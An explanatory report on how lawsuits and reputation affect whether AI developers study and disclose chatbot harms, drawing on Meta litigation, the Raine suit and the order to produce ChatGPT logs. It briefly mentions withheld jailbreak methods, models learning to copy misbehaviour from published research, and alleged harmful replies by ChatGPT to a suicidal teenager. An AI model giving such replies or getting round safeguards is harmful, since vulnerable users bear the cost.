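Suppose a developer is deciding whether to study a possible harm from its chatbot. The study costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of finding a harm that would cost $20 million to fix. If the developer leaves the harm unfixed, there is a 20% chance that users sue, in which case it will pay $50 million if it didn't know about the harm and $150 million if it did. For simplicity, assume the study never misses the harm and the fix removes it completely.

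If the developer doesn't run the study, its expected cost is 30% × 20% × $50 million, or $3 million. If it runs the study and fixes anything it finds, the cost is $1 million plus 30% × $20 million, or $7 million. If it runs the study and ignores the result, the cost is $1 million plus 30% × 20% × $150 million, or $10 million. The table also shows what happens if courts punish ignorance as severely as knowledge.

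| Choice | Ignorance costs $50m in court | Ignorance costs $150m in court |
|---|---|---|
| Don't study | $3m | $9m |
| Study and fix | $7m | $7m |
| Study and don't fix | $10m | $10m |

Under the first rule, the developer saves $4 million by not studying the harm, and not studying is the cheapest choice unless the chance of a suit exceeds 47%. Under the second rule, the threshold is about 16%. The appeals court expected companies to review their safety anyway to avoid lawsuits, but it was therefore right only about companies that face a high enough risk of being sued.

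The developer's choice not to study may be bad for everyone else. If the harm to users amounts to $50 million whether or not they sue, that choice leaves an expected harm of $15 million, which the developer could have prevented for $7 million. But the developer expects to pay only a fifth of that $15 million.

In this example, the developer would skip the study even without the extra penalty for knowing. If courts charged $50 million whether or not the developer knew of the harm, studying and not fixing would cost $4 million, while not studying would cost $3 million. The penalty does affect whether the developer fixes a harm it has found. At a 20% chance of a suit, ignoring a known harm has an expected cost of $30 million, so the developer will pay $20 million to fix it. Without the penalty, ignoring it would have an expected cost of only $10 million.

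This is a problem for proposals to encourage research by limiting punitive damages. If a cap reduced the developer's cost for a known, unfixed harm from $150 million to $75 million, the developer still wouldn't run the study, and a developer that already had the results would no longer pay for the fix.

The penalty can deter research that a company wants for other reasons. Suppose the same study would also bring in $3 million by helping the developer improve its product. Without the penalty, the developer would run the study but not fix the harm, at a net cost of $1 million. With the penalty, its cheapest option after running the study would be to fix the harm, at a net cost of $4 million, so it would skip the study and expect to pay $3 million. Legal protection for internal research would help in this case, but outsiders would probably need access to the results to make sure someone acted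 on them.

Punishing ignorance more heavily would do more to encourage studies, but courts would have to decide which studies a reasonable company would have run, and hindsight makes this difficult. In another of Viscusi's experiments, mock jurors who considered a railroad's decision before an accident favored taking the risk, while those who judged it after an accident imposed punitive damages. After a suicide, a jury could similarly conclude that the developer obviously should have run a particular study, even if nobody had proposed it at the time. A narrower rule would apply only when the company had a specific warning, such as a rise in flagged conversations or a researcher's rejected proposal.

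### Reputation

Besides legal costs, a developer considers its reputation with customers, investors, regulators and its own staff. Concern for reputation can be a reason either to stay silent or to disclose.

Suppose that a lawsuit would also cost the developer $100 million in lost business. If the developer doesn't run the study, there is a 6% chance that the harm exists and leads to a suit, so the lost business adds $6 million to its expected cost, bringing the total to $9 million. Running the study and fixing any harm it finds would be cheaper, at $7 million. Studying is cheaper whenever the business at risk exceeds about $67 million. But if announcing the fix would cost $10 million in bad publicity, that threshold rises to about $117 million.

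The study also has a 70% chance of finding nothing wrong, and the developer could advertise that result if customers would believe it. If a clean result were worth more than about $5.7 million, the study would pay for itself. This is the incentive in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Because it depends on customers trusting the result, a safer company has another reason to want independent checks.

Viscusi describes a study of 29 product liability suits in which he and Joni Hersch found that awards against companies led to significant falls in their share prices compared with those of similar firms. Newspaper reports of pending suits also lowered share prices. These falls partly reflect expected legal costs, so they don't show how much was due to lost reputation. They also don't show how investors would have reacted if a company had disclosed the danger before anyone sued.

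Regulators can discourage reporting by investigating every company that reports a problem and leaving the silent ones alone, or encourage it by treating prompt reports leniently and punishing concealment. Employees matter mostly after a study exists, because there is more to leak and researchers who see their work buried may resign or go to the press. If leaks doubled the chance of a suit to 40% for a developer that studied the harm and ignored it, the cost of that option would rise from $10 million to $19 million.

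Companies can sometimes avoid publicity even after someone sues. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and a settlement can keep internal documents from reaching a public trial. A company might therefore pay a plaintiff more than the claim is worth to protect its reputation.

### Whether good records protect careful companies

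Kierans and colleagues argue, by contrast, that thorough records of how a developer manages risk can improve safety and reduce the developer's liability, because the records help the developer prove it took reasonable care.

Part of this is plainly right. A developer that found a problem in March, tested a fix in April and released it in May is much better off in court with dated records than without them. Van der Merwe and colleagues also expect real precautions to reduce liability by preventing injuries and making a finding of negligence less likely.

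The evidence that records reduce costs overall is thinner. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear energy research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers. These experts confirmed that comprehensive records of good governance can significantly reduce liability and make insurance and financing easier to get. Their opinion is useful, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of what companies with good and poor records actually paid.

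The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also caps nuclear operators' liability for radiological accidents, a protection AI developers lack. Kierans and colleagues say aviation's strict standards for documenting software reduced uncertainty about liability without stifling innovation. But those standards apply to the whole industry, so an aircraft software company can't save money by keeping fewer records than its rivals. An AI developer that volunteers to document every concern may create evidence against itself that its rivals don't.

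A good study could make it cheaper for a developer to defend itself against unfounded suits. In the worked example, the chatbot is harmless in 70% of cases. Suppose that even then there is a 20% chance that someone sues. The study would have to save about $29 million in each unfounded suit to make up for the $4 million the developer saves by not doing it. That is a lot for one family's claim, but it could be realistic if thousands of users sued together.

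Viscusi's own research offers some evidence that measuring risks can benefit a company. He asked state judges to choose, as if for a drug company, between an old drug with a known 1 in 100,000 risk of death and a new one with a best estimate of 1 in 150,000. The new drug's true risk was uncertain and could have been as high as 1 in 50,000. In Viscusi's account, 57% chose the old drug, and the judges explained that companies receive less blame for well-known hazards. If juries feel the same way, a developer could gain by measuring a suspected risk from its chatbot and warning users about it.

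The two sides mainly disagree about companies that find a danger and reasonably decide not to remove it. Suppose a developer learns that ending conversations about suicide would prevent some deaths, but would also cut off many people who find the conversations helpful. It might be right to continue them, but its records would show both a careful decision and an expectation that some users would die. Kierans and colleagues would have the developer document the tradeoff, while Viscusi's experiments suggest that a jury might punish it for doing so. Viscusi therefore wants legal protection for companies' risk analyses. If this kept the analyses from juries altogether, it would also protect companies that had made the tradeoff badly.

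AI developers have records even if they run no studies. They store conversations, and their software may flag messages for signs of self-harm, as the Raine family alleges it did with Adam's messages, even if no employee reads the results. Courts have not settled whether an automated flag that nobody read counts as knowledge. If they decide that it does, a developer with flagging software could be liable as if it knew of a danger it had never studied, and refusing to run the study would do much less to limit its liability.

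## What court records and former employees show

The best evidence so far on whether legal risk discourages companies from studying harm comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Thousands of individuals, more than a thousand school districts and dozens of states have sued Meta over harm to young users, and discovery has produced chats in which its researchers discuss what lawyers told them. The public has seen far less of what AI developers' lawyers tell researchers.

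### Four documents about research on teenagers

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta began producing documents the following January. Four of them contained researchers' chats about legal advice. When the District pointed this out, Meta claimed privilege and demanded the four documents back.

Judge Yvonne Williams read the chats in private and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion*, dated October 23, 2025. In two of the documents, researchers relayed advice from Meta's lawyers to remove parts of their research. Those parts showed that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, and government investigators could have used them. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. The fourth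 was about a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams quoted the lawyers' advice to "remove," "block," "button up," "limit" and "update" research.

The chats date from November 2022 to July 2023. By then Meta faced federal litigation over teenagers' mental health, so its lawyers could expect plaintiffs to ask for this research.

In an October 2021 interview, Meta's president of global affairs denied that the company commissions research and then buries unwelcome results. The District argued that Meta had given up its privilege by making statements like this. Williams disagreed, because a general denial doesn't reveal any particular legal advice. A company can therefore publicly deny burying research and still keep its lawyers' advice about that research confidential.

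The District won on the crime-fraud exception. The law keeps legal advice confidential partly so that lawyers can talk their clients out of breaking the law. The protection ends when a client uses the advice to further a crime or fraud. In the District, the exception also covers other misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system." The side seeking the documents must show probable cause to believe the client consulted a lawyer for help with such conduct and misused the advice.

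Probable cause means reasonable grounds for a belief, which is much less than proof. Williams found it because the advice would help obscure Meta's liability in the federal litigation. In a footnote, she said she was not deciding whether Meta had engaged in a crime, fraud or misconduct.

The order is good evidence that Meta's lawyers tried to influence research on teenagers, although the chats contain researchers' accounts of the advice, not the lawyers' own words. The order gives no evidence that Meta destroyed anything. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) reports that a Meta spokesperson called the discussions routine and appropriate, and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed."

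### Other courts and the same documents

Plaintiffs in California made the crime-fraud argument about the same four documents in federal and state court. The federal court rejected it on January 12 (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*), and a state judge in Los Angeles did the same three days later.

The federal judge asked whether anyone had destroyed evidence or altered it irreversibly. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, goes through the answers document by document:

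- The first two documents discussed changing the proposal for a study called MYST, but an employee wrote that the language "ultimately" stayed the same. Meta had already produced seven versions of the study.
- The disputed messages in the third didn't mention altering evidence. At most, they showed that researchers had discussed redesigning the study with lawyers.
- The fourth concerned edits that a lawyer suggested to a set of slides. The slides did change, but Meta had kept the earlier versions.

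The judge left the chats privileged but ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions, and warned that the ruling would lose its basis if those versions did not exist. State attorneys general lost another privilege challenge in May, over a slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026), but Meta again had to hand over the original version.

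Earlier drafts of the research may be more useful than the chats to someone studying harm. By comparing drafts, plaintiffs can see which findings were removed after a lawyer read the research. But there are no drafts to compare if a lawyer stopped a study before anyone wrote a proposal.

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different law and partly because they considered different evidence. The federal judge considered sworn statements from Meta employees that lawyers had never advised them to delete, conceal or alter research data, results or conclusions. Williams refused to consider such statements, according to *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, filed in support of Meta. She also declined to reconsider her order. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney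 Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports her view that Meta was using "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the chats.

The business groups argue that Williams's reasoning could apply to almost any advice on legal risk. For example, company lawyers routinely tell employees not to write "this is negligence" in an email, because a plaintiff could present one person's loose wording as the company's conclusion. If making a company harder to sue counts as misconduct, that advice would lose its protection too.

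They are right that "obfuscating" liability is a vague test, but their example is much more innocent than what the chats describe. An engineer who replaces "this is negligence" with an exact description of the fault takes no information away from the company's managers, whereas a researcher who removes a finding about teenagers from a presentation leaves the executives who attend it knowing less about their users.

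Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn the order before the case proceeded. The court refused in July 2026. It said it could intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The refusal left Williams's order in place but did not establish that it was correct.

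The Los Angeles ruling may matter more to AI developers than Williams's. As the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote it, the judge held that the privilege covers advice on the direction of future research, how to characterize it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Under that rule, if a lawyer advised an AI developer not to study delusions among its users, plaintiffs could show that the developer never ran the study, but not that a lawyer had advised against it.

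A federal judge in Oakland, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, took a narrower view of the privilege in August 2026. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports her view that a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which the privilege doesn't protect. She added that even when a lawyer's instruction to change a report is privileged, the researcher may be able to testify about what it contained before the change. A developer sued in many courts therefore can't count on its lawyers' involvement to keep its research secret.

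### A researcher's account of legal review

Gonzalez Rogers was deciding whether Jason Sattizahn, who had studied users of Meta's virtual reality products, could testify about the company's lawyers. Sattizahn is one of six current and former Meta employees who gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on their allegations in September 2025 and then sent him written questions.

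In his answers, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, he says that lawyers reviewed research on "sensitive" subjects, including harm to children, at every stage. He says they often told him that

- he could not run a study or use a method, because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results;
- he had to change a study so that it collected less incriminating data;
- he could not analyze data in ways that might make Meta's products look harmful;
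- he had to word his reports so as to limit the risk to Meta, and could share them only with certain colleagues.

Frances Haugen, then a Facebook employee, leaked internal research in 2021. Sattizahn says that after the leak, lawyers reviewed nearly every report he published inside the company and edited the results, and that they threatened researchers who objected.

Meta disputes this. According to the senator's questions, the company denied that lawyers could approve or reject research projects and said they never edit results. A spokesperson also said Meta had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn replies that the whistleblowers performed many of those studies, and the number is irrelevant if Meta designed the studies to avoid finding harm.

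Sattizahn is right that the number of approved studies doesn't answer his main allegation. It is evidence against the idea that legal risk simply made Meta stop studying harm, but it doesn't show how many proposals Meta turned down or what changed in those it approved. If researchers had proposed 190 studies, refusals would be rare, but if they had proposed 360, Meta would have refused half. The company could test his account by letting an outsider compare a random sample of proposals and reports before and after legal review.

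The two sides also disagree about an interview in which a mother described sexual harm to her child, who was under 13. Meta erased the data. Its spokesperson said privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn says the team never interviewed the child or recorded identifying details, and that the mother consented. If so, the rule Meta cited doesn't explain the deletion. A surviving consent record would do much to settle the dispute.

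Sattizahn's account and the four documents support each other, since they come from different researchers and describe similar advice. But he is a committed critic of Meta. Because he worked mainly on virtual reality, Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether his testimony was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram, though she declined to exclude it altogether. Five days later Meta settled with the states, so that jury never reached a verdict.

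### The verdicts against Meta

Two juries ruled against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled teenagers about keeping them safe from sexual exploitation and imposed $375 million in penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*. A Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google's YouTube to pay a combined $6 million to K.G.M., a young woman who had started using social media at age six. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that jurors voted 10–2 that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users. Meta and Google said they would appeal.

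In August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to remedy the harm, bringing the total in that case to $942 million, according to Gil (2026) in *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*. Later that month Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. About $5 billion of that depends on whether competitors accept similar terms. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, adds a $25 billion penalty from a separate privacy case to reach $42 billion.

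The settlement also gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, raw data and internal documents. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. If so, the litigation will have given regulators better access, but parents and academics little. The exception may be a new foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, which Scientific American reports is also part of the deal, though its value will depend on what data Meta gives it.

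Internal research clearly helped the plaintiffs. According to the newsletter psstpsst, both March cases depended on the companies' own documents, and EPIC, a privacy organization, says that the states relied heavily on Meta's research and communications. Nobody can say exactly how much the research helped, because jurors also heard other evidence. Still, without internal documents, the Los Angeles jury would have found it much harder to conclude that Meta knew of the danger.

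Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, told CNBC that the research was especially damaging where it conflicted with what Meta told the public (quoted in Currier, 2026). For example, the plaintiffs in the federal litigation claimed in their brief that Meta's researchers found "severe" problematic use among 3.1% of Facebook users and "mild" problematic use among 55% (The Markup, 2026). According to the brief, the company published only an estimate that at most 3.1% of US users experienced problematic use.

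A lawyer for the plaintiffs called the published statement a lie, but the figure could be accurate if the published research counted only severe cases as problematic use. Many readers would still get the wrong impression. AI developers face the same choice of definition when they decide how clear the signs of psychosis or mania must be before they count a user. They could avoid much of the problem by publishing separate rates for clear and milder signs.

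### What other companies may learn

Some people worry that the verdicts will lead companies to stop studying harm. CNBC, quoted by Currier, observed that Facebook had hired social scientists partly to show it took risks seriously, and that their work had become a liability. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* summarizes the concern that companies will become less willing to examine the effects of AI tools, whose long-term impact is still unclear.

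Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, expects the opposite. She told Northeastern Global News that financial penalties were probably necessary and that platforms now have an incentive to work out how to be safer. Haugen's account supports her. In NPR's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026), Haugen says that Facebook weighed different ways of building its product and repeatedly chose profit over safety. If jurors saw it that way, they punished Meta for ignoring what it learned, and a company that acts on its research has less reason to fear a similar verdict.

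A penalty for ignoring known dangers could encourage companies to fix them and still discourage new studies. The March verdicts don't show how a jury would treat a similar company that had never studied its users, so they can't show that ignorance would have been safer.

The available evidence on Meta suggests that legal pressure changed the content of its research more than the amount. According to Sattizahn, lawyers changed studies, edited reports and restricted who could read them, but researchers still completed many studies. If AI developers respond the same way, a public list of their studies would miss much of the problem. It would include a study that lawyers had redesigned to avoid finding harm, and readers would take its inclusion as a sign of openness.

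All of this happened before the verdicts, which could still have a stronger effect. If Meta now proposes fewer studies of harm, legal fear would be one possible explanation, and the company's layoffs in the spring of 2026 would be another. Legal fear would be the more likely explanation if research on harm to users fell much faster than other research.

AI developers would also find it hard to plead ignorance. Olson notes that they have extensive records of internal warnings, tests and product decisions, and that their executives have publicly warned of catastrophe. Olson also cites legal experts who say that Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from suits over what users post, doesn't cover text a model writes itself. If those experts are right, developers can't rely on it. But large penalties take years to arrive, so executives who expect to pay in 2032, if at all, may care more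 about next year's growth.

### The Raine case and other suits against OpenAI

By March 2026, OpenAI, Google and Character.AI faced consumer safety and wrongful death suits over their chatbots, according to Futurism. The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025.

Some of the family's most serious allegations concern OpenAI's instructions for its models. Their amended complaint alleges that the company's guidelines in 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI instructed the model in May 2024 not to change the subject or end such conversations, and in February 2025 removed suicide from the list of content the model must always refuse. The family didn't need discovery to find these guidelines because OpenAI had published them.

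The case is therefore an example of how openness can increase a developer's legal risk. If OpenAI had kept its guidelines private, the family would have had to wait for discovery to learn how they changed. But the guidelines don't explain why OpenAI changed them. The company could have had a good reason, since a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. Records of what it tested before each change would show whether it had checked this.

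OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. In November 2025 it told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That may be true, but ChatGPT may also have given him harmful replies. In *Our approach to mental health litigation*, published the same month, OpenAI promised to handle such cases with care, transparency and respect. It said the complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal to limit how much sensitive material became public. Privacy is a reasonable ground for sealing a dead teenager's conversations, but sealing them leaves the public with excerpts chosen by each side.

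Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections." New Mexico's case against Meta also concerned what the company told people about safety, and the attorneys general suing OpenAI will presumably also look for internal findings that contradict public statements.

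### Whether lawsuits changed what OpenAI admits

The clearest sign that a lawsuit affected OpenAI's disclosures suggests that it made the company more open. On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI said it thought it was important to share more "now" because recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises weighed heavily on it. Two months later, it published its figures on user distress.

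The suit very likely made some difference, though the timing doesn't prove that it caused either disclosure, because OpenAI was also under pressure from journalists. Once a company has been sued over a problem, it has less to gain from staying silent about it and more to gain from showing that it is working on a fix. We can infer little from this about problems that no plaintiff has discovered. The public record doesn't show whether lawyers removed anything from the two posts.

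In the main report of OpenAI holding back research, published in December 2025, Wired wrote that the company had become more reluctant to publish findings on AI's negative economic effects and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One was Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT*. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI.

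Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should build solutions and not only publish research on hard subjects. He reasoned that OpenAI has to take responsibility for the outcome because it puts AI into the world. That is a fair argument about how to divide staff time between research and products, but a weak one for withholding a finished study, because publishing it takes little work and doesn't prevent anyone from building solutions.

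It isn't clear which findings, if any, OpenAI decided not to publish, and the report relied partly on anonymous sources. But if the report is right, fear of liability was probably not the main motive. Someone who loses a job to automation would struggle to sue OpenAI over it, while a forecast of widespread job losses could damage the company's reputation with customers, politicians and the public. The episode is better evidence that concern about reputation can discourage disclosure than that fear of lawsuits can.

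The claim that AI developers' lawyers block or water down studies of harm to users is still an inference from Meta's case. The inference is reasonable, because AI developers face similar suits and their lawyers know what happened to Meta, but there are reasons to doubt it. Sattizahn describes a system of legal review that followed a major leak, and the four documents date from after the federal litigation began. OpenAI published its distress figures when families were already suing it, and a company following the advice in those documents would probably not have done so.

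The lack of direct evidence from AI developers is not yet very informative. Meta's researchers wrote their chats between November 2022 and July 2023, and Williams described them in a public order in October 2025, more than two years after the last one. If litigation against OpenAI moves at the same pace, any similar advice its lawyers gave after the Raines sued would become public between late 2027 and mid-2028.

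## The reasons for withholding data and how well they hold

An AI developer might keep its records private because it fears lawsuits, but developers also have reasons they can defend in public, the strongest of which is privacy. Even a good reason to withhold 20 million transcripts from researchers may not justify withholding a single percentage calculated from them.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and removing their names doesn't make the conversations anonymous. A user might mention being a nurse in a town of 20,000 people, having twins and having lupus. If 1 resident in 100 is a nurse, 1 in 30 has twins, 1 in 500 has lupus, and these traits are unrelated, the expected number of residents with all three is 0.013. Anyone who finds a resident who matches has almost certainly found the user. Software that looks for names and phone numbers would probably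 leave all three details in.

Netflix released the film ratings of about 500,000 subscribers without their names. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that an attacker who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their dates could pick out that person's record 99% of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. An attacker needs a second source to put a name to the record, and Narayanan and Shmatikov used public reviews on the film site IMDb. They identified two subscribers from a small sample.

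Chat logs contain much more detail than film ratings, and AI has made it easy to search for the second source. In December 2025 Anthropic published interviews its software had conducted with professionals about AI. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University then used widely available AI models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, in some cases identifying the scientist. People who discuss their published work are unusually easy to trace, so the rate for ordinary ChatGPT users would probably be much lower. But if a company published 20 million conversations and attackers could trace only one in a thousand, that would still be 20,000 conversations.

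Logs also describe people who never used the chatbot, such as a user's spouse or patients, and the user can't consent on their behalf.

Privacy is a very good reason not to publish transcripts. It is a weaker reason to keep outsiders from studying them, because the companies already use them. OpenAI trains models on consumers' chats unless the consumers opt out. Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, says that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with." Collecting less would protect users, but it would also remove the best evidence of how chatbots affect them. The Center for Humane Technology accepts that privacy is a serious concern but argues that leaving the data solely with AI companies is riskier.

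### The order to hand over 20 million chats

Judges have weighed the privacy objection in a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training ChatGPT on their work without permission, and they want chat logs as evidence. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In July 2025 the publishers asked the court for 120 million, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with personal details removed, and the publishers accepted.

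OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November 2025 and ordered the company to produce all 20 million conversations. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected that the order covered highly personal ChatGPT conversations from people with no connection to the case, but did not mention that it had proposed the 20 million figure.

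OpenAI had a better objection in its court filing. *OpenAI slams court order* quotes the company's explanation that its cleaning process does not try to remove information that is private but not identifying, such as a journalist's work on a news story. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) added that nobody had asked or notified the users.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that Wang had relied on:

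- The sample contained 20 million logs out of tens of billions.
- OpenAI removed identifying details.
- A protective order restricted how the parties could use the material.

According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, Stein also reasoned that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phone calls were secretly recorded, because the users had voluntarily disclosed their chats to OpenAI. The distinction is fair, but few users expected a newspaper's lawyers to read their chats.

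The safeguards differ a lot in strength. A smaller sample exposes fewer people but doesn't protect anyone whose chat is in it, and de-identification has the weaknesses that Li's study illustrates. The strongest safeguards are probably the protective order and the technical controls that OpenAI says it added to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. The ruling therefore supports supervised access to logs much more than their release.

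In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

Researchers who study harm need ordinary conversations for much the same reason the publishers did. Wang found that logs without the publishers' content could still be relevant to OpenAI's defense. The publishers could not have worked out how common copying was from only the conversations OpenAI selected, just as researchers could not work out how common delusions were from only flagged conversations.

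OpenAI also offered the publishers "high-level data classifying how ChatGPT was used in the sample," which it described as a way to preserve privacy. A psychiatrist who asked what share of the sample showed signs of delusion would be requesting the same kind of data. If the share were 0.07%, 14,000 of the 20 million conversations would show such signs. But only the publishers' lawyers and consultants may examine the logs, and they are looking for evidence about copyright.

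### The legal risk of sharing

A company can also be taken to court for sharing users' data. In the best-known case, Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, built a personality quiz that about 270,000 Facebook users installed. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data on those users' friends, so it obtained information from about 87 million profiles. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, which used it to target advertisements in the 2016 US election.

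Facebook paid the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) $5 billion in 2019 over its privacy practices. In 2022 Meta agreed to pay $725 million to settle a class action, according to EPIC's *Meta Fined $25 Billion by New Mexican Court for Violating Privacy*. New Mexico did not join most other states in settling their Cambridge Analytica claims for about $459 million in August 2026, and on October 21 a judge ordered Meta to pay it $25 billion.

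The judgment punished Meta for deceiving the public, not for sharing data with a researcher, although an AI company's lawyer could cite the sum as a reason never to give researchers anything. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that jurors found 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives willfully deceptive under the state's consumer protection law. Nine of them concerned the company's response to Cambridge Analytica, and others its policies on hate speech, violence and misinformation.

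Judge Francis Mathew found that Facebook kept making promises after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them. For example, Facebook said after the scandal that it would tell users when apps had misused their data, but it notified them about only two apps out of thousands (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Mathew also wrote that Facebook's promise to users that they controlled their data "was false" (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

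The penalty was large because of how the jury counted violations. It counted 2.1 million, roughly the state's population, for each of 11 statements carried by major news outlets. For each of 15 statements made through Facebook's own channels, it counted 1,386,648, based on an estimate of the state's Facebook users. The total was about 43.9 million violations. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, Meta would have owed nearly $219.5 billion. Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation, which comes to about $1.2 billion for each deceptive statement carried by a major news outlet.

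Meta may never pay the full New Mexico penalty. It argued that the state hadn't shown that anyone there saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them, and it plans to appeal. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) report in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that legal experts think the company has a strong basis for seeking a reduction.

The main danger for an AI developer is failing to do what it promised. A developer that tells users vetted researchers may study their chats, and then enforces the rules it described, would be doing something quite different from what Mathew punished. Promising complete privacy and then quietly sharing transcripts would be much closer to it. Developers that may later want to support research should therefore be careful about making sweeping privacy promises.

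Companies have also overstated what privacy law requires. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers, including Laura Edelson, who were studying political advertising with a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook cited its settlement with the FTC, but an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

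### Security and dangerous information

Each extra copy of a chat log increases the risk of theft. In November 2025, while it was fighting Wang's order, OpenAI disclosed that attackers had stolen the names and email addresses of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, an outside analytics company. The theft didn't include chats, but it shows that a developer's own defenses don't protect data it has shared with another company.

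Some records are dangerous to release even without personal details. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why AI companies keep safety work private, concludes that companies are right to withhold successful methods of getting around the safeguards of capable models already in use. Similarly, if OpenAI published the exact mental health signals that trigger an alert to parents, a teenager could learn to avoid them.

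The essay also mentions the risk that future models will learn from published research that AI systems misbehave in certain ways, and then copy the behavior. Developers can reduce this risk by filtering the research out of their training data, so it is a weak reason to withhold the research from people.

Security is a better reason for withholding details than for withholding aggregate figures. Nobody can break into a system or evade a suicide safeguard by learning that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning. But if a company reported, for example, that one of its models gave usable weapons instructions in 8% of attempts and another in 0.1%, attackers would know which to try. The company could give such figures to a regulator or an embedded evaluator first, and publish them once it had fixed the weakness.

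### Trade secrets

Usage data are commercially valuable. They show which tasks customers pay for and where a model fails, and a rival could train its own model on millions of ChatGPT replies. Records of product experiments could save a competitor months of work. These are good reasons to hand over large sets of logs only with restrictions on their use.

Companies can also treat safety knowledge as a trade secret. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues, who found that developers of self-driving cars kept crash data to themselves partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. "The data is the new gold," one interviewee said. A chatbot developer that discovered how to stop a model from endorsing delusions might advertise the safer product without explaining the method. That would reward the developer for its research, but its competitors'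 users would remain at risk.

When a company withholds information, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it is guarding against competitors or avoiding embarrassment. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals'.

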